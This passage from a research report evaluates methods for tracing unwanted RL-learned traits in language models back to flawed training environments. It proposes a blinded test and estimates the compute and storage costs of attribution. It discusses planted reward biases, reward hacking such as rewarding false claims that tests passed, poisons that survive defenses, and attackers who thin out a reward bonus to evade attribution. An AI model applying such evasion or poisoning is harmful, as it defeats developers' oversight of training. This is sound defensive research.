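| Cosine similarity with the trait's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| First 200 steps, in random order | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Each gradient method did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the trait, beat all of the methods on two of the three seeds. Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have beaten them on all three, and would have required knowing only that the cause lay in that period.

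Gradient size does well here because, under GRPO, only groups with unequal rewards contribute to the gradient, and their contributions are similar in size. The bonus made rewards unequal by going to only some rollouts in a group. Steps with boosted rollouts therefore tended to have large gradients, regardless of which word the bonus favored. Developers who compare environments by gradient size could mistake large gradients for a sign of a flaw. An environment whose tasks the model solves about half the time has many groups with unequal rewards, so it can have large gradients even if nothing is wrong with it.

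The test also made it hard for a good method to stand out. Nautiyal recorded one gradient per step, so a method had to give every rollout in a step the same score, although only about half of them had earned the bonus. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have had a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58. Within the first 200 steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, as did a random ranking.

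### Fluency and results that flip

To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal generated new answers from the model saved at step 100 and computed a gradient for each. The measure here was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an answer containing the word scores higher than an answer without it from the same group. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

Nautiyal also ranked the answers by fluency, the average log-probability the model assigned to each token. Fluency uses no gradients or information about the trait, yet it did at least as well as every gradient method on all three models. With seed 2, for example, fluency and gradient size both had an AUC of 0.72, while the two scores based on gradient direction had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.65.

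Fluency predicts the trait because most answers already had it by step 100, when between 82% and 93% contained "QZXBT", depending on the model. An answer without the word was therefore unusual for the model and had a low probability, so any score that tracks typical text will appear to find the trait. If this explanation is right, the effect should be weaker where the trait is less common, and fluency did have its lowest AUC in the model where 82% of answers contained the word.

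Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The results below are AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.73 (0.66–0.79) |
| 1 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 0.52 (0.43–0.62) |
| 2 | 0.63 (0.57–0.69) | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) |

Size separated the answers on seed 0, direction did on seed 1, and both did on seed 2, so a developer with only one of these runs could have reached any of three conclusions. When the same seed 1 model generated new answers, the AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The confidence intervals did not account for this because they reflect only the variation among answers in one batch, not the variation between batches or training runs. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction had to clearly beat both chance and size, and it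 did so on none of the three seeds.

One signal held on all three: the gradient of the word's own tokens partly matched the target built from the model's answers. The signal probably disappears in whole answers because the word is only a few tokens of a long text. This suggests scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts, but the evidence comes from a single made-up word. Nobody knows whether scoring short passages would work for a trait such as sycophancy, which isn't tied to a particular word.

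### The checklist

Nautiyal turned these problems into a list of checks for anyone who evaluates attribution in reinforcement learning.

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Rank by gradient size alone, with no target | Crediting a method for finding steps with large updates |
| Work out the chance score and the best possible score before choosing a pass mark | Running a test that no method could pass |
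| Confirm that the compressed gradient covers the parameters and tokens involved in the trait | Scoring gradients that cannot contain the signal |
| Build the target from places where the trait really occurs | Comparing rollouts with a gradient that points elsewhere |
| Rank by fluency, and control for it | Mistaking typical text for the trait |
| Repeat with several seeds and several batches of answers | Reporting a lucky run |

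Investigators should also check that each run is what they think it is. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed an interrupted attempt and mixed its checkpoints and marked rollouts with those of the new run. It looked like a normal completed run until Nautiyal compared its rollout count with the expected count.

### Rare causes and false accusations

A method with a respectable AUC can still flag mostly clean examples when poisoned data is rare, because AUC does not depend on the proportion of poisoned examples. That proportion was half in a test by Rosser and Lee and 5% in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, mixes between 66 and 97 unsafe examples with 10,000 harmless ones, which is less than 1%.

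Suppose a method's scores for clean and poisoned examples are normally distributed with the same spread, and the investigator sets the cutoff to catch half of the poisoned examples. The table shows the resulting precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

| Share of data that is poisoned | AUC 0.73 | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 43% | 98% |
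| 1% | 3% | 13% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 50% |

If 1% of the examples are poisoned and a method has an AUC of 0.73, about 97 of every 100 examples it flags would be false positives. That AUC is near the top of the range for the gradient methods in BehaviorTrace, and it makes a method look useful on a balanced test.

If one of 147 environments caused the behavior, the average number of other environments that score above it is 146 × (1 − AUC). That is about 39 at an AUC of 0.73, 15 at 0.90 and 1.5 at 0.99.

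How much false positives matter depends on what the investigator does next. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) argues that extra ones do little harm when the aim is to clean a dataset and retrain the model, because losing some good examples hardly affects it. Developers who drop a supplier, or use dozens of training runs to test a suspect, need much higher precision. They could still use a mediocre ranking as a shortlist for group tests.

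### Scoring predictions against retraining

Precision and AUC measure how well a ranking matches labels. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues used to test TRAK, instead measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. It is the rank correlation between the sum of the method's scores over each subset and the result of retraining on that subset.

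Randomness in training lowers this score even for a good method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for ordinary correlation, and it is nearly the same for ranks:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it. For the image classifier and two small language models, this correction gave the same accuracy as averaging five runs per subset, with two to five times fewer training runs. None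 of these three models was trained with reinforcement learning, where runs may vary more.

The choice of subsets can also make the score misleading. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary conversations and tried to find the bad advice by attribution. The best method scored 0.87 on the 10 subsets used to develop it, but −0.05 on 20 new ones. Random scores would usually fall between −0.44 and 0.44, so the method did no better than guessing on the new subsets.

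The true labels did no better, with a score of 0.04. Each new group was a random 685 examples, so it contained 342 pieces of bad advice, give or take 13. These groups were too alike for the labels to predict which removal would matter. Six of the development groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, so they differed in what gradient methods measure. That choice partly explains the high score on the development groups, and the low score on the new groups does not show that the method is uninformative.

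Epifano's results also show that the bad advice certainly caused the misalignment, but deleting a quarter of it only lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 26.8%, and deleting half lowered it to 26.3%. The remaining examples were enough to teach nearly the whole trait. A method that finds every planted example can therefore be useless for predicting the effect of removing a few of them, and a good test should score methods on both.

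*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up individual scores also loses information. Suppose a trait appears only if training includes one of environments A and B together with one of C and D. Of the six possible pairs, AB and CD do not produce the trait, and the other four do. Each environment belongs to two pairs that produce it and one that does not, so all four environments should get the same score. Every pair then has the same total, which cannot predict which pairs produce the trait.

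### What planted causes leave out

Planted causes are usually concentrated and recognizable, which makes them easier to find than many natural ones. Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model on the rest.

| Method | Planted examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
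|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The influence functions found more of the planted examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples they selected helped much less. It may matter which planted examples a method finds, although the difference could also be chance variation between single training runs. More importantly, the same methods failed on most of Olmo 3's natural behaviors, so success on the planted test did not predict success on diffuse traits.

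The language model judge did best because bad financial advice is easy to recognize from the text. In BehaviorTrace, an even simpler method, searching for "QZXBT" and combining the results with the rewards, nearly recovers the correct answer. Gradient methods would be worth the extra computation when a cause does not resemble its effect, but tests with an obvious planted cause provide little evidence about that case. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* comes closer to testing it because its backdoor examples closely resemble the clean ones. In its tests, parameter-gradient methods consistently did poorly, while the paper's own method, which uses gradients of the model's internal representations, had nearly 100% precision.

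The models are small, too. Nautiyal's had 1.5 billion parameters, and Nautiyal names scale as a limitation of the results.

Most planted causes come from researchers who are not trying to hide them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison for supervised fine-tuning that survived 11 defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that even someone who knew how they had planted the poison could not filter it out. An attacker who supplies environments and knows that the laboratory logs gradients might also target the attribution method itself, for instance by spreading a reward bonus so thinly that no rollout stands out. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research rarely considers participants who manipulate their own attribution scores.

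### Hiding a flawed environment among clean ones

Nobody appears to have published a test that hides one flawed environment among clean ones and scores how well different methods find it. Several studies include parts of this design.

- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a language model grader, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Each run had one dataset and one bias, so there was no other environment to suspect. They scored how well an AI agent could tell from the logs when the cheating began.
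- Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, used GRPO to train a separate model on each source of data, all from the same starting model. They wanted to know which sources are worth learning from, and none contained a planted flaw.
- *Traceprop* (2026) attributes predictions to whole source tables and compares its scores with a ranking by gradient size. It beat that ranking on three of four datasets by 4 to 16 percentage points and lost on the fourth. The data were tables of records such as loans, and no reinforcement learning was involved.
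- *AuditBench* (2026) gives auditors models with hidden behaviors, but asks them what the behavior is, not which data taught it.

Cost is part of the explanation. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which presents a collection of environments for agents that operate computers, called an environment-level comparison prohibitively expensive with reinforcement learning and used supervised training on a stronger model's attempts instead.

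A small model would make the experiment affordable. The researchers would choose 30 environments, give each an equal and fixed share of the rollouts, and train 30 models. In each run, a different environment would have a flaw that rewards a different trait. Every model should first get the same supervised fine-tuning, so that all 30 traits start at a low but measurable rate, perhaps 1%, and no one can identify the flaw from the starting model.

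Each environment is flawed in exactly one of the 30 runs, so a method that always picks the same environment, perhaps because that environment's gradients are always large, will be right only once. The researchers can also test all 30 models for every trait, so the 29 models trained without a particular flaw provide a baseline rate for its trait. If a flaw had no effect, the model trained with it would have the highest rate of that trait only about one time in 30.

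The model will not learn to exploit some of the flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried eight combinations of dataset and bias, and in two of them the model never learned to exploit the bias. If a quarter of the flaws fail here as well, 22 or 23 runs will remain. That is about enough to distinguish a method that identifies the right environment 80% of the time from a simple ranking that does so 40% of the time, with the usual 80% power.

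At least half of the flaws should reward something that does not look like the trait. For example, an environment might reward a model for reporting that its tests passed, while the test prompts measure unsupported claims in summaries of medical articles. Each run should also contain two environments that do not cause the trait but that a weak method would probably identify as causes. One would often bring out the trait and penalize it, and the other would have many groups with unequal rewards.

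Clean environments are hard to find. One public collection that Zarov and colleagues used in their run returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another included problems with no text. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a method for planting checkable flaws that would be useful here, but that method starts from a clean environment too. Datasets from different suppliers may also share tasks. Huang and colleagues traced 1.45 million items from reinforcement learning datasets to 20 original sources, so researchers would have to remove duplicates before treating two environments as separate.

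One group would plant the flaws and another would search for them without knowing where they are. The searchers would get the records a careful developer might keep: rollouts with their rewards, a gradient sketch per environment for every 100 updates, and regular checkpoints. They would compare every method with rankings that need no attribution, such as gradient size, the number of groups with unequal rewards, a word search, and a language model that reads a sample of rollouts. The main results would be how often each method ranks the environment that caused the behavior first, where chance is 3.3%, and the average number of environments ranked above it.

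Ten more runs should have no flawed environment. Instead, supervised fine-tuning should teach the trait at full strength before reinforcement learning starts. The correct answer in these runs is that no environment is responsible. These runs are needed to measure how often a method attributes the trait to an environment when the cause lies elsewhere.

A flaw in every task of one environment affects about 3% of the rollouts, slightly more than the 2% of poisoned data that Guo and colleagues needed for a backdoor. In a follow-up, the researchers should vary the share of flawed tasks. They could repeat some runs with the flaw in half, a tenth or a hundredth of the environment's tasks, with each smaller set of flawed tasks contained in the larger ones. Flawing fewer tasks may not weaken the effect, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can make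 its effect stronger.

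## Compute and storage costs at frontier scale

Searching saved logs for a trait costs a few dollars, while retraining a large model repeatedly, leaving out a different environment each time, would cost billions. To compare the methods, suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 200 environments and 10 million rollouts.

### The example run

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero, which has 660 billion parameters, took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, those roughly 101,000 GPU-hours would cost about $250,000, or 5 cents per rollout. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on 1.2 million rollouts from 21 environment configurations, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters.

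Frontier runs probably cost much more per rollout, because agents now work on longer tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that rollouts will soon use half a million tokens each, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial reason to make compute look expensive by comparison. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout on a hard software task, with 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task. A reader replied that the total was 10 to 100 times too low, mainly because laboratories would want about 10,000 rollouts per task.

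Rollout lengths also vary widely. They averaged about 3,700 tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports raising the limit from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.49 for Nvidia's H100 GPU in April 2026, and *ThunderSync* (2026) gives $6.69 for the newer B200.

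| Quantity | Assumed for the example | Reported for published runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 660 billion; 1 trillion |
| Environments | 200 | 21; 147 |
| Rollouts | 10 million | 1.2 million; 5.3 million |
| Updates | 2,000, with 5,000 rollouts each | 10,400, with 512 rollouts each |
| Rollout length | 50,000 tokens | 3,700 on average; limit of 64,000 |
| GPU price | $2.50 an hour | $2.49; $6.69 |
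| Cost per rollout | $1 | About $0.05, from reported GPU-hours |

The example run therefore costs $10 million and takes 4 million GPU-hours. On 10,000 GPUs, it lasts 400 hours, or about 17 days. GPU prices change quickly, so multiples of the original run are a better guide than dollar amounts.

### Retraining

The cost of a retraining experiment is

training mixes × seeds per mix × fraction of training repeated × cost of the original run

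The table assumes that the trait's rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, as in Nautiyal's experiment. It also assumes that a restart repeats half of the run and that 10% of group tests give the wrong answer.

| Design | Runs | Fraction repeated | Multiple of the original run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each environment separately, detect a drop of 0.3 | 201 mixes × 41 seeds | 1 | 8,241 | $82 billion |
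| Regression on random halves | about 100 | 1 | 100 | $1 billion |
| Test one suspect, detect a drop of 0.3 | 3 mixes × 16 seeds | 1 | 48 | $480 million |
| The same test, with restarts | 3 mixes × 16 seeds | 0.5 | 24 | $240 million |
| Search by halves for one culprit | about 20 | 1 | 20 | $200 million |
| The same search, with restarts | about 20 | 0.5 | 10 | $100 million |
| Test one suspect with restarts, detect a drop of 0.6 | 3 mixes × 4 seeds | 0.5 | 6 | $60 million |

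Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. A search by halves on the example run would have cost 4% of that budget, and removing each environment separately would have cost 16 times the budget. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million over about a year, so they could not have afforded most of these experiments, though their own training runs presumably cost less than the example.

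Final training runs took only 10–23% of the three companies' research and development compute. Much of the rest went to experiments, and developers could use some of those for attribution with little extra compute. If they chose the environments for each experiment at random and tested every resulting model for unwanted traits, they would collect data for the regression on random subsets. The estimates would apply to the experimental models, which are usually smaller than the released one.

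The formula also leaves out failed runs. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 (46% more) with failed attempts. Published totals often exclude this extra compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for its reinforcement learning run, excluding tests, retries, discarded runs and ablations.

How much of the training a developer must repeat depends on how it was arranged. Tang and colleagues ran one stage of reinforcement learning, used the resulting model's shortest correct answers to fine-tune the original pretrained model, and then ran two more stages. To test an environment from the first stage, a developer would have to repeat that stage, the fine-tuning, and both later stages. If the environment was first used in the second stage, the developer could start from the fine-tuned model.

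Short reruns can make many seeds affordable. Liu and colleagues checked their RL-IF scores with 3,200 reruns, each covering only two rounds of training. For the example run, 3,200 reruns of two updates each would cost 3.2 times as much as the original run, or $32 million. Running each one for all 2,000 updates would cost $32 billion. Short reruns test whether the scores predict immediate effects, but not whether those effects last.

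### Computing gradients

Developers who record gradients during training avoid most of the extra computation. An investigator who starts afterwards has to repeat the forward and backward passes, at a cost of

rollouts scored × cost of a forward and backward pass on one rollout

In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generating rollouts took 81% of the time in a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The remaining 13–19% covered all other work, including the backward pass. If the example run has similar proportions, repeating the passes on every rollout would cost about 15% as much as the run itself, or $1.5 million.

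Denain and Wu use a formula that allows a rough check:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

If the model is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and the two passes take six operations per active parameter per token, the 500 billion tokens in the example require 1.5 × 10²³ operations. At Denain and Wu's peak speed for the H800 GPU and their assumed utilization of 15–35%, this costs $0.3–0.7 million. The 15% estimate is therefore on the high side if the software keeps the GPUs as busy as ordinary training does.

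At the speed Shu and colleagues reached with Rho, a 1-billion-parameter model, scoring 10 million answers would take only about 330 GPU-hours, but the model in the example is a thousand times larger and writes much longer rollouts.

Following a rollout's influence through later updates takes more computation. In Liu and colleagues' control tasks, RL-IF's attribution made each round 36–83% longer, not counting retraining on the filtered data. With a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, attribution and retraining together made each step about 1.5 times as long. The method also needs the model's parameters from every update in the period it covers. Covering the whole example run would require 2,000 copies of 2 terabytes each.

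### Storing gradients and checkpoints

The size of a gradient log is

gradients stored × numbers per gradient × bytes per number

At two bytes per parameter, one full gradient of the example model takes 2 terabytes. A sketch of 65,536 four-byte numbers takes 262 kilobytes. The monthly costs below assume a storage price of $20 per terabyte.

| What developers store | Size of each | Number | Total | Cost per month |
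|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient of every rollout | 2 TB | 10 million | 20 million TB | $400 million |
| Full gradient per environment, every 100 updates | 2 TB | 4,000 | 8,000 TB | $160,000 |
| Sketch of every rollout | 262 KB | 10 million | 2.6 TB | $52 |
| Sketch per environment, every 100 updates | 262 KB | 4,000 | 1 GB | $0.02 |
| Parameters after every update | 2 TB | 2,000 | 4,000 TB | $80,000 |
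| Parameters and optimizer state, every 100 updates | 10 TB | 20 | 200 TB | $4,000 |

Sketches of every rollout cost almost nothing to keep. Checkpoints cost more, but keeping 20 of them, with the optimizer state needed to restart training from each, would cost only 0.04% of the run's price per month. Keeping the parameters from every update would cost under 1% a month. But writing 2 terabytes at an assumed 10 gigabytes per second takes 200 seconds, and each update in the example lasts 12 minutes, so the software would have to save in the background to avoid delaying training.

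It is less clear whether one small sketch per rollout is accurate enough. The random error would be no larger than in Nautiyal's small model, but a trait's signal could be weaker. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that larger compressed gradients gave substantially better attribution. If a developer kept a 256 × 256 table of numbers for each of 400 layers, the log for the example run would grow to about 1,000 terabytes, and reading it at 10 gigabytes per second would take 29 hours.

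Li and colleagues save space by approximating each table as the product of one column and one row, which takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The example log would then shrink to about 8 terabytes and take 14 minutes to read. In one of their tests, with 233,000 training examples, an existing method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. The approximation cut the total to 11 seconds. They also applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

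TRAK-style methods also need a matrix with one row and one column per number in the sketch. For a sketch of 65,536 numbers, the matrix takes 17 gigabytes, which fits on one modern GPU. A sketch ten times as long would need a hundred times as much memory, or 1.7 terabytes. Nautiyal used an equivalent matrix with one row and one column per rollout, which suited a small run but would take 400 terabytes for 10 million rollouts.

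*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can capture each example's gradient during ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, without changes to the training code. It can store each layer's inputs and error signals instead of the full gradient. The gradient can be recovered from these exactly, but they take more space as the text gets longer. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, they take less space than the gradient only for texts under 4,096 tokens. At 50,000 tokens, they would take about 12 times as much space as the gradient, so the software would have to compress them or add up the full gradient first.

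Published speed tests use much shorter texts or smaller models than the example run. The *dattri-LLM* tests used models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, with sequences of 512 tokens. *Bergson* (2026) measured gradient collection for models with up to 12 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, while the example run produces 500 billion tokens.

### Logs, checkpoint tests and activation directions

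The rewards from 10 million rollouts take 40 megabytes at four bytes each. The text takes about 2 terabytes, and a word search through all of it is limited mainly by reading speed. At 10 gigabytes per second, that is a little over three minutes. For traits that a word search can't find, a language model has to read the rollouts, at a cost of

rollouts read × tokens per rollout × price per token

Assuming $1 per million tokens, reading every rollout costs $500,000, and reading a sample of 500 from each environment costs $5,000. The sample is enough to detect a trait that appears in a few percent of rollouts, but will probably miss one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

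Comparing checkpoints costs

checkpoints × responses per checkpoint × cost per response

Testing for a trait with 1,000 responses from each of 20 checkpoints costs $600, at $0.03 per response (2,000 tokens at Mechanize's price). If the trait appears only in long agentic tasks of 50,000 tokens, each response costs $0.75 and the total rises to $15,000.

Scoring a rollout against an activation direction takes only a forward pass, so scoring every rollout with a frozen copy of the model would cost about as much as having a model read them all, $500,000. Developers can avoid most of that cost by saving activations as the model generates the rollouts. If each layer has 8,192 activations per token, averaging them over a rollout's tokens leaves 16 kilobytes per layer to store, or 0.16 terabytes for 10 million rollouts. An investigator could later compare these averages with any direction at that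 layer, though the comparison would be less reliable than with a frozen model.

### Smaller models and shorter runs

Running the experiments on a small model would save far more than any change to their design. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240–288 GPU-hours for one reinforcement learning run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At $2.50 an hour, the search by halves would cost about $14,000 on such a model. Even removing each of the 200 environments in turn, with 41 seeds each, would cost $5.9 million, less than the original run. In *LatentGym*, four runs that each left out one environment took about 270 GPU-hours in total.

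These runs used one or a few kinds of task. Spread over 200 environments, 288 GPU-hours is about 1.4 GPU-hours each, probably too little to teach most traits. Even if each run had to be 100 times as long, a binary search over the environments would cost $1.4 million, or 14% of the cost of the original run.

Using a smaller model to save compute helps only if that model learns the trait. Tang and colleagues compared models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters and found that the larger one learned from fewer samples and performed better. The larger model also developed habits that its training was not designed to produce, including anthropomorphic language in its reasoning. A small model may therefore need more rollouts to learn the same behavior, and it may never learn behaviors that depend on the larger model's abilities.

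DeepSeek tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the results gave it the confidence to train the 660-billion-parameter one. This shows that small models can help choose a training method, but it is weak evidence that they pick up the same side effects as large models from the same environments.

Before starting group tests, developers should train the small model on all 200 environments and check whether the trait appears. If it does, they can use the small model to choose a suspect and test that suspect on the large model. Suppose the small search uses 0.14 times the compute of the original run, the test of one suspect uses 6 times, and a search on the large model with restarts uses 10 times. Searching on the large model and testing the suspect it finds then uses 16 times the original compute. Starting with the small search uses 6.14 times if it identifies the right environment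 and 22.14 times if it does not, since developers then also need the large search and a second test. The small search therefore saves compute on average if it is right more than about 38% of the time.

Short runs of the full-size model avoid the problem of scale, but they may end too soon to reveal some traits. Tang and colleagues describe an initial "discovery" phase, in which the model finds new ways to solve problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it refines them. A short run might reveal a trait that begins during discovery but would miss one that grows slowly during sharpening. *MOLT* (2026) describes a test of training software in which a 753-billion-parameter model went through 28 updates on 256 GPUs, excluding those that generated rollouts. The average reward stayed level at about 0.56. The test was meant to check the software, but it shows how little reward can change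 in so few updates.

### How long an answer takes

The waiting time for a retraining experiment is

consecutive rounds × length of the original run × fraction repeated

Extra GPUs shorten the wait only if the runs can happen at the same time, which the rounds of a search by halves cannot.

| Method | Cost, as a multiple of the original run | GPUs in use at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute gradients for every rollout | 0.15 | 10,000 | 2.5 days |
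| Test one suspect with restarts, detect a drop of 0.6 | 6 | 120,000 | 8 days |
| Search by halves, with restarts | 10 | 20,000 | 81 days |
| Search by halves, full reruns | 20 | 20,000 | 163 days |
| Regression on random halves | 100 | 1 million | 17 days |

A developer may start training the next model before an 81-day search ends. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit, even though it relied on reward records and did not wait for reruns. Sketches and saved activations shorten the investigation only if developers decided before the run began to record them.

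If the next run is about to start, developers can repair or drop the environment that the reward records and gradient scores suggest is the most likely cause, and test whether it was responsible later. If the 200 environments are equally large, dropping the wrong one changes half a percent of the training mix. Training the next model with the flawed environment could mean repeating part of a $10 million run.
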